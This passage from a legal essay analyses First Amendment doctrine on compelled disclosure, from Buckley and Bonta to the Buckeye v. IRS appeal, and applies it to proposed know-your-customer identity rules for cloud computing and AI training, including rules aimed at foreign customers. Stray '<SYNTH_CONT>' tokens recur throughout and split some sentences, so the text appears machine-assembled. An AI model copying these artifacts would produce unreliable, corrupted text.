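The disclosure requirements passed the test because they told voters where a candidate's money came from and discouraged corruption, and because officials could hardly enforce the contribution limits without them. The Court thought the $10 and $100 reporting thresholds might well be too low, but it left the choice to Congress because the figures were not "wholly without rationality". That reasoning will be hard to overcome for a challenger who argues only that a reporting threshold should be higher.

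Small parties had asked for a blanket exemption. The Court refused, but said a party would not have to disclose its contributors if it showed a "reasonable probability" that officials or private persons would subject them to threats, harassment or reprisals.

The Socialist Workers Party met that standard in 1982. It had about sixty members in Ohio, where state law required it to name its contributors and the people it paid. At trial the party proved that it had received hate mail and threatening calls and that someone had fired shots at one of its offices. It also proved that 22 members nationwide, four of them in Ohio, had lost jobs in a single year because of their membership, and it had evidence of a long FBI campaign against it. In *Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* the Court exempted the party from disclosing both its contributors and the people it paid, but left the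 law in force for everyone else.

*Doe v. Reed* (2010) involved about 137,000 people who had signed a petition in Washington State for a referendum on a law extending the rights of same-sex domestic partners. Groups asked for the names under the state's public records act, and some planned to post them online. Signers sued to block the release.

The Court voted eight to one to uphold the records act as it applied to petitions in general. Chief Justice John Roberts applied exacting scrutiny in the majority opinion. He reasoned that making names public helps catch forged and mistaken signatures that officials miss, and that most petitions are about matters such as taxes or land use, where signers have little to fear. He added that the more serious the actual burden, the stronger the government's interest must be. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but doubted that the First Amendment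 protected the signers' anonymity. The signers could still argue that disclosure was unusually dangerous for this petition, but a federal judge rejected their evidence as too weak in 2011.

### California's files of charity donors

Charities that raise money in California must register with the state's attorney general and renew every year. The attorney general required them to attach Schedule B, a federal tax form that lists major donors. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes the rule that the form must list donors who gave more than $5,000 in a tax year or, for some charities, more than 2 percent of total contributions. About 60,000 charities renewed each year, and nearly all had to file the form.

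Two conservative organizations, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, had been sending California their forms without donors' names since 2001, according to Steptoe's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California Donor Disclosure Rules for Charities*. The state began to insist on the names around 2010 and threatened fines and the loss of registration, and both groups sued.

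#### What the trials showed

California said that it needed the forms to catch fraud and self-dealing, such as a donor getting improper favors from the charity he supports. The trial judge looked at how the office used the forms and found no concrete case in which collecting them in advance had helped. Of roughly 540 investigations over ten years, five had involved a Schedule B, and in those five the investigators could not recall whether the office had held the complete form before the investigation began.

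The state also promised to keep the forms confidential, but it had kept that promise poorly. The plaintiffs found nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on the attorney general's public website, including dozens they found the day before one of the trials. An expert witness discovered he could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a digit in the web address. The Foundation's supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and violence. The judge ordered the attorney general not to collect the two groups' forms.

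The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the appeals judges thought that the First Amendment did not require narrow tailoring here, that having the forms on hand made investigations more efficient, and that new security measures had removed any significant burden on donors. This was a plausible reading of the older cases. Another appeals court had upheld New York's very similar rule, as Mittman recounts in *First Amendment Freedoms Diluted*, and neither *Buckley* nor *Doe* had mentioned narrow tailoring as part of the test.

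#### The added requirement

The Supreme Court struck down California's rule 6–3 in July 2021. Roberts accepted that preventing charity fraud is an important interest, but held that the rule must be narrowly tailored to that interest as well as substantially related to it. It need not be the least restrictive means available. He drew the tailoring requirement from *Shelton*, reasoning that a court cannot judge how heavy a burden is without asking how much of it is unnecessary.

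California lost because of what Roberts called a "dramatic mismatch" between its purpose and its method. It collected sensitive information about donors to tens of thousands of charities, though the information would matter in only a handful of cases. When the state suspected a charity, it could send a subpoena or an audit letter. California objected that a letter would warn the charity and slow the investigation, but it had little evidence for this and had not seriously tried the alternatives. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded in *Americans for Prosperity Found. v. Bonta* that the state was mainly saving itself trouble. Roberts wrote that "administrative convenience" is not a sufficiently important interest, as quoted in Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California Donor Disclosure Rules* (2021).

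Two other points in the opinion would matter to anyone challenging a confidential government file. Roberts wrote that disclosure to officials alone can deter people, a point Gorsuch repeated in the New Jersey subpoena case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021) notes that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already collects the same names. Roberts gave this little weight, reasoning that each further demand adds to the risk that someone will decide not to give.

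#### Why the whole rule fell

The trial judge had protected only the two groups that sued, but the Supreme Court invalidated the requirement for every charity in California. A person who challenges a law on its face must usually show that it has no valid applications. In First Amendment cases, however, a court may strike down the whole law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones.

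Roberts thought the rule fit its purpose poorly in every case, because California asked every charity for its donors' names before it had any reason to. It made no difference to him that many donors would not mind and that some like public recognition, because the rule unnecessarily swept in all the donors who did have reason to stay anonymous.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan. She argued that the older cases had required challengers to prove that disclosure would probably expose them to real harm, and had demanded a closer fit between the rule and the state's purpose only as the proven harm grew. She objected that the majority had freed thousands of charities from the rule because a few had reason to fear disclosure. She also accepted that the state's investigators used the forms to detect possible misconduct early. SCOTUSblog's *Divided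 court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) reports her warning that the ruling could spread to other disclosure laws, including those on campaign contributions.

Her account of the earlier law is hard to dismiss. *Buckley* and *Doe* required each group of challengers to prove that its own fears were justified, and *Bonta* removed that requirement when the disclosure rule itself is poorly tailored to its purpose. But the decision also depended on the state's unusually poor record of using the files and keeping them confidential. An agency that could show it used its files often and had never leaked them would have a stronger case.

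#### How many justices agreed on the test

Six justices agreed that California's rule had to be narrowly tailored and was not, but they did not agree on what to call the test or how strict it should be.

| Justices in *Bonta* | Standard for compelled disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Kavanaugh, Barrett | Exacting scrutiny for every type of association | Rule invalid for all charities |
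| Thomas | Strict scrutiny | Rule invalid, with doubts about ruling beyond the parties |
| Alito, Gorsuch | Left open, since the rule failed either way | Rule invalid for all charities |
| Sotomayor, Breyer, Kagan | Exacting scrutiny, with a fit that loosens as the burden shrinks | Rule valid on its face |

The Thomas More Law Center had argued that exacting scrutiny applied only in election law and that disclosure rules elsewhere should face strict scrutiny. Roberts answered that the test applies "regardless of the type of association" and noted that the Court had applied it outside elections before. Only two justices joined that part of his opinion. But the dissenters also used exacting scrutiny, so six justices in all accepted the label, and none suggested that rational-basis review would be enough for California's rule. Lower courts have sensibly treated exacting scrutiny as the minimum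 standard when the government compels disclosure of a donor list.

### The questions in order

A judge who follows these decisions would take a disclosure rule through roughly the following questions.

1. Does the government compel the disclosure, or does it attach the disclosure to a benefit that it could refuse to give? If there is a benefit, the judge may never reach exacting scrutiny.
2. Would the information reveal an association that the First Amendment protects? A rule that reveals only ordinary purchases gets rational-basis review, and the government nearly always wins.
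3. Does the demand burden that association? The challenger has to show this. For an attack on the whole rule, a risk of deterrence may now be enough. Someone who wants an exemption from an otherwise valid rule still needs evidence like that of the Socialist Workers Party.
4. What interest does the rule serve, and is it important enough to justify a burden of this weight? From here on the government has to persuade the judge. Preventing fraud or corruption qualifies, and saving officials' time does not.
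5. Does this particular information have a substantial relation to that interest? Alabama lost at this point, because the members' names could not help to show whether the NAACP was doing business in the state.
6. Is the rule narrowly tailored? The government must explain why it could not question fewer people, ask for less, or wait until it had grounds for suspicion, and it should be able to show that it considered doing so.
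7. If the rule fails, how much of it falls? The judge may strike it down entirely or free only the group that sued.

Judges do not always treat these questions separately. Roberts himself treated the sixth as part of the third, and a court may assume that a burden exists and move on to the question of fit. But the order matters to the parties, because the government can win on the first two questions without justifying the disclosure. In a challenge to a know-your-customer rule, the second question may well be the hardest for the challenger, because an account with a cloud company is primarily a purchase.

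### What courts have done with *Bonta* since

Campaign disclosure laws have held up in court better than Sotomayor feared. Two months after *Bonta*, the First Circuit upheld a Rhode Island law requiring groups that spend at least $1,000 a year on election advertising to report their larger donors. The judges applied the new tailoring requirement and found the law narrow enough, partly because donors could avoid being named by not letting the group use their money for such advertising.

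In 2023, the Tenth Circuit held that Wyoming's disclosure law was not narrowly tailored as applied to a gun-rights group that the state had fined for failing to name the donors behind a radio advertisement. The group did not earmark contributions, and the state had given it no workable way to tell which donors had paid for the advertisement and which had simply supported the group.

In 2022 the Eighth Circuit applied exacting scrutiny to a South Dakota law on disclosing information about a cause's paid workers rather than its donors. The law required paid circulators of ballot-measure petitions to supply contact details, including home addresses, for a directory that members of the public could obtain. The court accepted that the state had an interest in preventing petition fraud, but it kept the law on hold because it thought the directory went well beyond what that interest required.

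#### Records held by a company

All these laws required the group or its own workers to disclose the information. Under a know-your-customer rule, a business holds it instead. Two disputes from the congressional investigation of the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol come closer to that situation.

The House committee had subpoenaed T-Mobile for three months of call records of Kelli Ward, who chaired the Arizona Republican Party. The records would show whom she had called and when, but not what was said. Ward argued that they would expose her political associates. In October 2022 a Ninth Circuit panel voted 2–1 not to block the subpoena while she appealed. The majority saw little sign that it would affect protected association, since the committee was investigating Ward's actions in a particular period, had not targeted her party, and had limited its request accordingly. The dissenting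 judge thought that a party leader's call records plainly did reveal political association and that *Bonta* required a closer look. The Supreme Court declined to intervene.

The second subpoena went to Salesforce, a cloud software company that the Republican National Committee used for email campaigns. A federal trial judge in Washington applied exacting scrutiny in May 2022 and ruled for the House committee, which by then had narrowed its demand and said it was not seeking donors' identities. The House committee later withdrew the subpoena, and the appeals court vacated the ruling, so it has no binding force.

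Neither court treated the First Amendment claim as defeated just because the company held the records. That helps cloud customers, who would otherwise lose the claim as soon as they opened an account. But the government won in both courts because each subpoena concerned one customer and one set of events, the kind of targeted request that Roberts had told California to make. That reason does not apply to a standing duty to collect customer information.

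#### The Buckeye Institute and the IRS

The most important appeal so far concerns the IRS's own collection of Schedule B, the federal form at issue in *Bonta*. The Buckeye Institute, a conservative policy group in Ohio, sued the IRS in December 2022 to stop it from collecting the names and addresses of large donors. The institute argued that if *Bonta* prevented California from demanding Schedule B, the IRS had no more right to demand it.

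The government answered that the cases are different because Congress gives something in return. Donors to such charities can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and no group has to accept the arrangement. The government's *Appellants Brief* (2025) called the reporting duty a condition on an "opt-in tax subsidy" and asked for rational-basis review.

The government relied on *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), where the Supreme Court held that Congress need not subsidize a charity's lobbying. Its *Petition to Appeal* (2024) also cites a 2003 Eleventh Circuit decision that upheld disclosure by political groups as a condition of their tax exemption. Roberts had left room for such an argument in *Bonta*, remarking that collecting revenue and granting tax-exempt status might raise different issues from a rule like California's, which could prevent a charity from operating in the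 state.

The trial judge, Michael Watson, held in November 2023 that exacting scrutiny applied, but he did not say that the IRS would fail it. The Buckeye Institute's timeline of the case records that he refused to rule for either side without a trial. FIRE's *Buckeye Institute v. Internal Revenue Service* explains that he let the government appeal first on the choice of standard. Confidentiality was in dispute here too, though the IRS's record was much better than California's. A brief by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), for 18 states, quotes Watson's finding that the IRS acknowledged at least fourteen unauthorized disclosures of information from charities' returns since 2010.

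The Sixth Circuit heard the appeal on April 29, 2026, the same day the Supreme Court decided *First Choice*, the New Jersey subpoena case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Discovery in Donor Disclosure Case Splits Appeals Panel* (2026), Judge Chad Readler was skeptical of the looser standard, and the panel was divided over whether the parties needed to gather more evidence. In the Institute for Free Speech's *Rule 28(j) supplemental citation of authority for The Buckeye Institute v. IRS* (2026), Buckeye's lawyers told the Sixth Circuit that *First Choice* confirmed the "broad applicability of exacting scrutiny" to demands for donor information. Their point had some force, but *First Choice* was about whether a group could sue, and it did not involve a tax benefit.

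On November 25, 2026, a divided panel upheld the IRS rule. According to Beihl (2026), in *In Free Speech v. Dark Money Disclosure Case About Large Nonprofit Donors*, the majority reasoned that Congress has constitutional power to oversee spending, including tax deductions, and that the disclosure statute is a valid use of that power. This reasoning is close to the government's argument about subsidies. It allows the IRS to demand a form in connection with a deduction even when the Constitution bars a state from demanding the same form, with the same names, to police charities.

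Another challenge began in July, when the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's legal arm sued to end the IRS's collection of donor lists (Cohn, 2026, *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists*). In a federal court in Washington, a privacy group has argued that the IRS rule needs heightened scrutiny and cannot survive it (Law360, *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court Told*). The Supreme Court would be more likely to take up the question if appeals courts disagreed.

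The subsidy argument would be hard to extend to most cloud accounts. Someone who rents a server pays a private company the market price and receives no special tax status for identifying herself. The government could perhaps argue that an export license is a benefit it may grant on conditions, but the identity check proposed in 2024 would apply to anyone opening an ordinary account, which requires no license.

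## Whether renting computing power is protected association or anonymous speech

A know-your-customer rule gets exacting scrutiny only if the names it collects reveal something that the First Amendment protects. An operator's file on a customer always reveals their business relationship. It may also reveal who works together through a shared account, or who is behind an anonymous publication. Courts have treated these relationships very differently, and they protect the business relationship least.

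### The customer and the operator

The leading case on commercial association concerned the Jaycees, formerly the Junior Chamber of Commerce, a national organization that admitted only men aged 18 to 35 as full members. Its Minneapolis and St. Paul chapters began admitting women in the mid-1970s. When the national organization threatened to revoke their charters, members complained under Minnesota's anti-discrimination law. In 1984 the Supreme Court held 7–0 that the state could make the Jaycees admit women.

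Justice William Brennan's majority opinion, available on FindLaw, distinguishes expressive association from intimate association, which covers family and similar ties that are small, selective and secluded. Brennan wrote that a large business enterprise seems remote from the concerns behind intimate association. A company's account with Microsoft is even more remote, so a cloud customer has to show expressive association.

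In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but wanted to settle first what sort of organization the Jaycees was. In her view, commercial association has only minimal protection. She thought a state could regulate commercial transactions in any rational way, and that nobody had a constitutional right to choose customers or suppliers without state restraint. She would treat an association as commercial unless its activities were predominantly of the kind the First Amendment protects.

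The Jaycees failed her test even though it took positions on public issues. It called its members customers and membership a product, and its national officers spent more than 80 percent of their time on recruitment. It also kept records for the most memberships sold, including 348 by one person in a year.

No other justice joined O'Connor's opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. But Bernstein (2009), in the encyclopedia article *Roberts v. United States Jaycees (1984)*, thinks the Court implicitly preferred O'Connor's approach to Brennan's when it let the Scouts exclude a gay scoutmaster in *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000).

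Customers get even less help from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dallas v. Stanglin* (1989). Dallas licensed dance halls for teenagers and barred most adults from them. The owner of one hall argued that the age limit violated the dancers' freedom of association. The Court disagreed, because as many as 1,000 people came each night, most of them strangers, and anyone of the right age who paid could dance. It called them "patrons of the same business establishment". Chief Justice William Rehnquist added that almost every activity, even walking down the street, contains "some kernel of expression", but that this is not enough for First Amendment protection. The age limit therefore got only rational-basis review.

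An operator's customers are much like the dancers. A bank, a game studio and a weather service that rent from the same data center have not joined together for any shared purpose. A complete list of Amazon's cloud customers would be commercially sensitive, but not a membership list. A company might quote Chief Justice Roberts's remark in *Bonta* that exacting scrutiny applies whatever the type of association, but the older cases behind that remark are about groups that advance beliefs, and a buyer and seller do not form such a group merely by making a sale.

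### The members of a group that shares an account

The Court might have decided *Stanglin* differently if Dallas had kept adults away from a political club that had hired the rink for the evening. A group does not lose its protection by paying for what it needs. O'Connor recognized that even the most expressive groups do some business, such as collecting dues, buying printing materials, renting lecture halls and serving coffee at meetings.

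A city can regulate the hall owner's business, for example by enforcing its fire code during a political meeting. If the city required the owner to write down who came, the owner's notes would be a list of people at a political meeting, even though the rental was a commercial transaction. The outcomes of the membership-list cases depended on what such a list would reveal about people and what might happen to them as a result.

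In the law-review article *Freedom of Association in a Networked World*, Strandburg (2008) argued for applying those cases to records that companies hold. She wrote after newspapers had reported that the National Security Agency had obtained a vast database of Americans' phone records. Analysts can use such records to map who associates with whom, even though the records do not show what anyone said. Strandburg expected this mapping to deter people from associating, because it could expose a group's existence, structure and members, lead officials to mistake a lawful group for an unlawful one, or mark someone as a member of a group they had never wanted to join.

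She answers the objection that the phone company already has the records by citing a 1983 Tenth Circuit decision about a bank's files. The judges reasoned that a demand for names would chill association "equally" whether officials got them from the group or from a third party. If that is right, the Fourth Amendment's third-party doctrine does not settle a First Amendment claim. Judges later handled the T-Mobile and Salesforce subpoenas in a way consistent with this view. Some scholars would protect association through the Fourth Amendment itself. Desai (2014) argues that associational freedom is a core part of that amendment, and that officials can now learn as much about people by looking back through stored records as they once did by watching them. An operator's log of IP addresses is that kind of record.

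Strandburg also shows how little a group needs to qualify as expressive. Under *Dale*, a group qualifies if it engages in expressive activity that the government could impair, even if its purpose is not to spread a message. Courts also defer to the group's own view of what would impair its expression. Even under *Stanglin*, the right extends to groups whose speech is not directly political. The newspaper, the charity and the three linguists who train a model in a minority's language would probably meet this standard.

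#### How much an account shows

The argument is less convincing for cloud accounts than for phone records. A year of phone records can show thousands of links between people, while a customer file shows one account and the people attached to it. The only certain connection between those people is that they own, pay for or use the same machines. Most people who share an account probably do so because they have the same employer.

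The NAACP's victory covered only its ordinary members, so it also matters which members a customer file names. A typical file names the people who sign for, pay for or control the account, who are more like officers. If the newspaper, the charity and the three linguists formed an organization with equal shares, each would hold 20 percent. That is below the 2024 proposal's 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners, so a linguist would count as one only if she had substantial control.

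The IP log could reveal more about ordinary members because it would cover everyone who used or administered the account, including a volunteer who logged in once to correct a spelling list. Although an investigator would normally need an internet provider's help to connect the addresses to names, a court that wanted to protect the group could object to the log and still accept the rest of the file.

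Strandburg acknowledges that loosely organized groups are difficult to fit into the precedents. They may have no fixed positions or membership, and nobody with authority to speak for them. That could describe people who meet on a chat server, train one model together and then drift apart. They may be doing exactly the kind of work the right to associate is meant to protect, but they would find it harder to show a judge that a group exists.

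Her conclusion also goes further than the cases. She writes that a broad demand for membership lists is unconstitutional unless the government limits it to organizations directly implicated in its purpose and needs the lists to achieve that purpose. But in *Buckley*, the Court let the government collect donors' names from political committees in general, without evidence against any particular one. The government could defend *Buckley* under her test by arguing that every committee is implicated in the financing of elections. It could make a similar argument about everyone who rents enough chips to train a dangerous model, but hardly about everyone who rents a small server for a few dollars a month.

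### The speaker and the public

The right to speak anonymously comes from a different line of cases. Los Angeles required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people who had produced and distributed it. A court fined Manuel Talley $10 for handing out leaflets without the required names. The leaflets called for a boycott of businesses that sold products from manufacturers that discriminated in hiring. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance, observing that persecuted groups throughout history had sometimes been able to criticize their rulers only anonymously.

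In 1988 Margaret McIntyre distributed leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 because its law required such leaflets to identify their author. The Supreme Court overturned the fine in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that an author's decision to omit her name is like any other decision about what to include in a text. He applied exacting scrutiny, which here required Ohio's law to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest.

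McIntyre wrote her leaflet on a home computer and paid a professional printer to make more copies. The Court protected her from having to identify herself to her readers, and it did not have to consider whether she could have hidden her name from the printer. A cloud operator is more like the printer than the readers. A rule that requires an author to show the operator her passport does not change the content of what she publishes, and she can still publish it under a false name.

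But governments have tried to find authors through their printers. In 1779 New Jersey's Legislative Council demanded that the printer Isaac Collins name the author of a pseudonymous article, and Collins refused. Justice Clarence Thomas cited this in *McIntyre* as evidence that the founding generation considered anonymity part of the freedom of the press. An author who trusts her supplier may still have good reason to fear an official who can inspect its records.

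*Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) supports that concern. An Ohio village required people who went door to door for a cause to get a free permit by signing a form at the mayor's office. Jehovah's Witnesses objected, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement 8–1. It rejected an appeals court's view that canvassers give up their anonymity by showing their faces at the door. A canvasser might be willing to face her neighbors and still not want her name on file with the mayor. If cloud operators had to report their customers, those customers' names would likewise end up in government files.

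The comparison is imperfect because the village's file was open to the public and nobody could lawfully canvass private homes without the permit. A writer who does not want to identify herself to a cloud operator, by contrast, can often publish on somebody else's website. The Court also suggested that a permit limited to commercial activity and fundraising might have been better tailored to preventing fraud.

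The claim to speak anonymously is strongest against the 2024 identity check, because it would cover people who run websites on cheap virtual servers. The claim is weaker for a training run, because nobody outside the data center hears or reads anything during the run. Whether training a model is itself expression is a separate question, and it is disputed. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that selecting the training data is an editorial choice like a newspaper editor's.

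### Identity checks for adult websites

In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an identity check that adults must pass before seeing material they have a right to see. Texas requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of the sites' content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can use government identification or transaction records, such as a mortgage. Industry groups argued that the requirement would deter many adults.

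The trial judge had applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, while the Fifth Circuit had applied rational-basis review and let it stand. The Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny by six votes to three. A law survives this test if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that this test was less stringent than the one the Court applied in 2004, when it found a federal law against similar material likely unconstitutional.

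Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a state may keep this material from children and may therefore use ordinary means of checking age. He concluded that adults "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification" and that the burden on them was only incidental. He compared the law to the ban on destroying draft cards, which the Court had upheld in 1968 even though some people burned their cards in protest. He was also unpersuaded by the privacy argument, because visitors identify themselves only to the website or its contractor, and both have an incentive to assure visitors of their privacy.

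Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that giving identification to a website is different from showing it at the door of a club, because the website might sell the information, hackers might steal it or someone might subpoena it. She cited *Bonta* on the deterrent effect, and a 1996 case in which the Court recognized that cable subscribers might fear disclosure of a list of who watched a sexually explicit channel.

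#### How far the decision helps a cloud rule

The government could adapt Thomas's reasoning to argue that nobody has a right to rent a server without identifying themselves. It is allowed to bar foreign hackers and sanctioned companies from renting American servers, and it cannot enforce that ban without knowing who the renters are. This is a good answer to a customer who claims a general right to rent anonymously.

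*Paxton* does not fully support the government's case, though. Thomas relied on the First Amendment's only partial protection of speech that is obscene for minors. FIRE objects in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the Court broke new ground by giving such speech less protection. Political websites and exile newspapers are fully protected, and Thomas accepted in a footnote that a burden on fully protected speech gets the same scrutiny as a ban.

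But the government may not need the idea of partly protected speech to get intermediate scrutiny. Courts generally apply that standard to laws that cover speakers regardless of their subject or message, and an identity check for servers usually applies regardless of what the customer puts on them. If a customer complains only about anonymous speech, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The 2024 training reports would be more vulnerable because they depended partly on whether a model could help spread "disinformation or misinformation".

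The Texas law also requires much less information. Websites need to know only whether a visitor is at least 18, and the law forbids them to keep identifying information after the check. The 2024 proposal would require operators to keep the whole identity file for years, partly so that investigators could request it. Thomas was confident that websites would protect visitors' privacy, but that does not address a customer's worry about the government.

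The *Paxton* majority also did not discuss the membership-list cases, since the websites' visitors were individuals rather than members of a group. A customer whose file would expose a group could therefore still ask for exacting scrutiny. This might differ little in practice from the intermediate scrutiny applied in *Paxton*, because neither test requires the least restrictive means. But in *Bonta* the Court expected California to show that it had seriously considered alternatives, while in *Paxton* it let Texas choose among reasonable methods.

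### Arguments for and against coverage

A group that wants to train a large model usually cannot afford its own data center, so it has to rent, and renting leaves a record. Strandburg similarly argued that effective association now depends on technologies, such as phones and email, that inevitably leave records with other companies. If the First Amendment did not cover those records, Alabama could have avoided its defeat in NAACP v. Alabama by demanding the NAACP's mailing list from a printing company. A group should not lose First Amendment protection for its records because it paid another company for a service.

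The government can accept that some cloud accounts reveal a group and still defend a general identity check. Every donor listed on California's form had given money to a charity, so every entry recorded an association, but most customers in a cloud operator's files bought computing time for their work. A judge could protect the unusual account that reveals a group without striking down the rule for everyone else. This argument is strong against a facial challenge, but it does not defeat an as-applied challenge by the group itself.

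Opponents of treating server rental as protected activity worry that the same reasoning would extend to buying paper, telephone service or office space, which people also use to speak. Ordinary rules about business records would then need a special justification. Aviel and colleagues (2025), in *From Gods to Google*, warn that under current law one could describe nearly every regulation of digital technology as a restraint on speech. They want the Supreme Court to find clearer limits, and *Stanglin* already supplies one in its rule that a kernel of expression is not enough to bring an activity under the First Amendment.

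That worry has less force if protection depends on what the records reveal rather than on whether the purchase is speech. In the T-Mobile case, the judges considered what the call records would reveal without having to decide whether buying phone service is a form of speech, and they still let the House committee have the records. Recognizing a claim only requires the government to justify its demand.

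This narrower position fits the precedents best. Under it, a court would treat a cloud account as a purchase unless the customer showed that the file would expose an expressive group or an anonymous speaker. But a judge could read *Stanglin* more broadly and reject the claim at the start.

### Which customers have the better claim

O'Connor's question about what a group predominantly does is useful for comparing customers, although she proposed it for disputes over whom a group must admit. An advocacy organization has the strongest claim. Suppose a human rights group rents servers to store testimony about police violence and train a program to search it. The account exists for the group's advocacy, and the log would help officials work out who had handled the testimony. The claim is stronger if the group is American, because foreign organizations abroad may have no First Amendment rights.

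Volunteer research groups can have a good claim too. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, released a large language model in 2022 trained on CoreWeave's chips. Its goal of making such models openly available was a position on a public question as well as a technical project. O'Connor thought that teaching and community service could be expressive, so a group would not have to campaign for anything to qualify. But a hundred strangers who split the cost of some chips and each train a separate model have a weaker claim, because they are more like the dancers at the Twilight Skating Rink.

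A person who rents a server alone to publish an anonymous website has no fellow members to protect, so she can rely only on the anonymous-speech cases. Those cases are less helpful when the law requires her to identify herself to a supplier.

Ordinary companies, such as the bank with its fraud detector, have the weakest claim, and trade-secret law offers them better protection. Making a profit is not decisive under O'Connor's test, since a commercial newspaper still engages mainly in protected expression. But she pointed out that a large commercial law firm is subject to discrimination law even if a substantial amount of its work is protected. A company that sells access to AI models may be in the same position, even if it publishes a lot of research.

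Such a company could try to rely on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create sites for same-sex weddings. Aviel and colleagues describe how quickly technology firms began to cite that decision. The ruling might help an AI developer resist a rule about what its models output, but a list of the developer's owners and payment details would still reveal little about anything except the business.

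The customers with the best claims to protection tend to rent the least computing power. A human rights group may need only one small server, while companies with a product to sell carry out most of the largest training runs.

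## Foreign customers and the Americans who work with them

A human rights group in New York that stores testimony on one small server has a good claim to associational privacy, but a Kenyan group in Nairobi that rents the same server and fills in the same form probably has none. The main federal rules target foreign customers. The 2024 proposal would separate them from Americans before an account opens, and the November 2026 rule is aimed at companies with headquarters or parents in China and other listed countries. Many of the people these rules identify therefore cannot invoke the First Amendment. But Americans also appear in foreign customers' files, and other Americans have to identify themselves to show that the rules do not apply to them.

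### Foreigners abroad and foreigners in the United States

In 2003 Congress limited HIV/AIDS funding to organizations with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. Several American groups wanted to stay neutral because it helped their work in some countries. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not impose the condition on them. The groups then tried to free their foreign affiliates from it too. Some affiliates shared the American groups' names and logos, but all were separate organizations incorporated abroad.

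The groups lost 5–3 at the Supreme Court in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020). Justice Brett Kavanaugh relied on the rules that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights and that separately incorporated organizations are legally separate. The foreign affiliates therefore had no First Amendment rights, and the American groups could not "export" their own rights to them.

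Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the majority had answered the wrong question. The American groups had conceded that their foreign affiliates had no rights of their own, and were asking the Supreme Court to protect only what they themselves said through those affiliates. Breyer also denied that there was an absolute rule that foreigners abroad have no constitutional rights. In a 2008 case about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the Court had considered practical circumstances, including how much control the United States had over the territory and what ties the person had to the country.

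One of his examples was a foreign student whose American public university revokes her admission over a political post she made while home for the summer. The 2024 proposal treats anyone located in the United States as a U.S. person, so the same student would be exempt if she opened a cloud account in Boston in May, but a foreign customer if she opened it in Shanghai in July. Kavanaugh's rule would leave her without a constitutional claim in July, which is hard to defend because she has the same American university and friends as in May.

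Foreigners who live in the United States are in a much better position. Kavanaugh acknowledged that they may have certain constitutional rights, and cited the 1945 case of Harry Bridges, an Australian-born union leader whom the government had tried to deport over alleged ties to the Communist Party. In that case, the Court said that foreigners living in the country have freedom of speech and of the press. Their rights have limits, particularly in elections. In 2012 the Court affirmed, without an opinion, a ruling that Congress may bar temporary residents from giving money to American candidates. But renting a server is not taking part in an election, so a Chinese researcher living in Boston could probably make the same claim to freedom of association as her American colleagues.

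### Americans' own rights in dealing with foreigners

Kavanaugh's remark that the American groups had chosen to work with foreign affiliates would be less useful to the government in a case about disclosure. He was explaining why the Americans could not complain that people might attribute their affiliates' views to them. People choose every association that the First Amendment protects, and the NAACP's members had chosen to join too. An American who objects to being identified as a foreign group's collaborator is asserting her own right, and *Alliance for Open Society* does not resolve that claim.

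#### Asking for foreign mail

The best precedent for her is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A 1962 law required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad if the Treasury considered it "communist political propaganda". Customs officials examined mail from designated countries at 10 or 11 screening points. The Post Office then sent the addressee a card, and destroyed the item unless the addressee requested it by returning the card within 20 days.

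In 1963 the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets. He sued instead of returning the card requesting delivery. The Post Office took his lawsuit as proof that he wanted such mail and promised to deliver it. He then objected to being on its list of people who had asked for communist propaganda. The Post Office stopped keeping the list in March 1965, before the Supreme Court ruled.

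The Supreme Court struck down the law anyway. Justice William O. Douglas rested the decision narrowly on the requirement that an addressee ask officials in writing for his own mail. He thought this requirement was almost certain to deter people, especially teachers without tenure and those who needed a security clearance. The government argued that returning a card was merely inconvenient. Justice William Brennan answered in a concurring opinion that the government may neither prohibit nor inhibit the exercise of First Amendment rights.

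Brennan also explained that the foreign origin of the mail did not defeat the claim because the addressees relied on their own right to receive publications. He wrote that the case might have been difficult if they had relied on the rights of the foreign senders. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, *Lamont* was the first case to hold definitively that listeners have rights that do not depend on the speaker's. It was also the first in which the Court struck down an act of Congress under the First Amendment.

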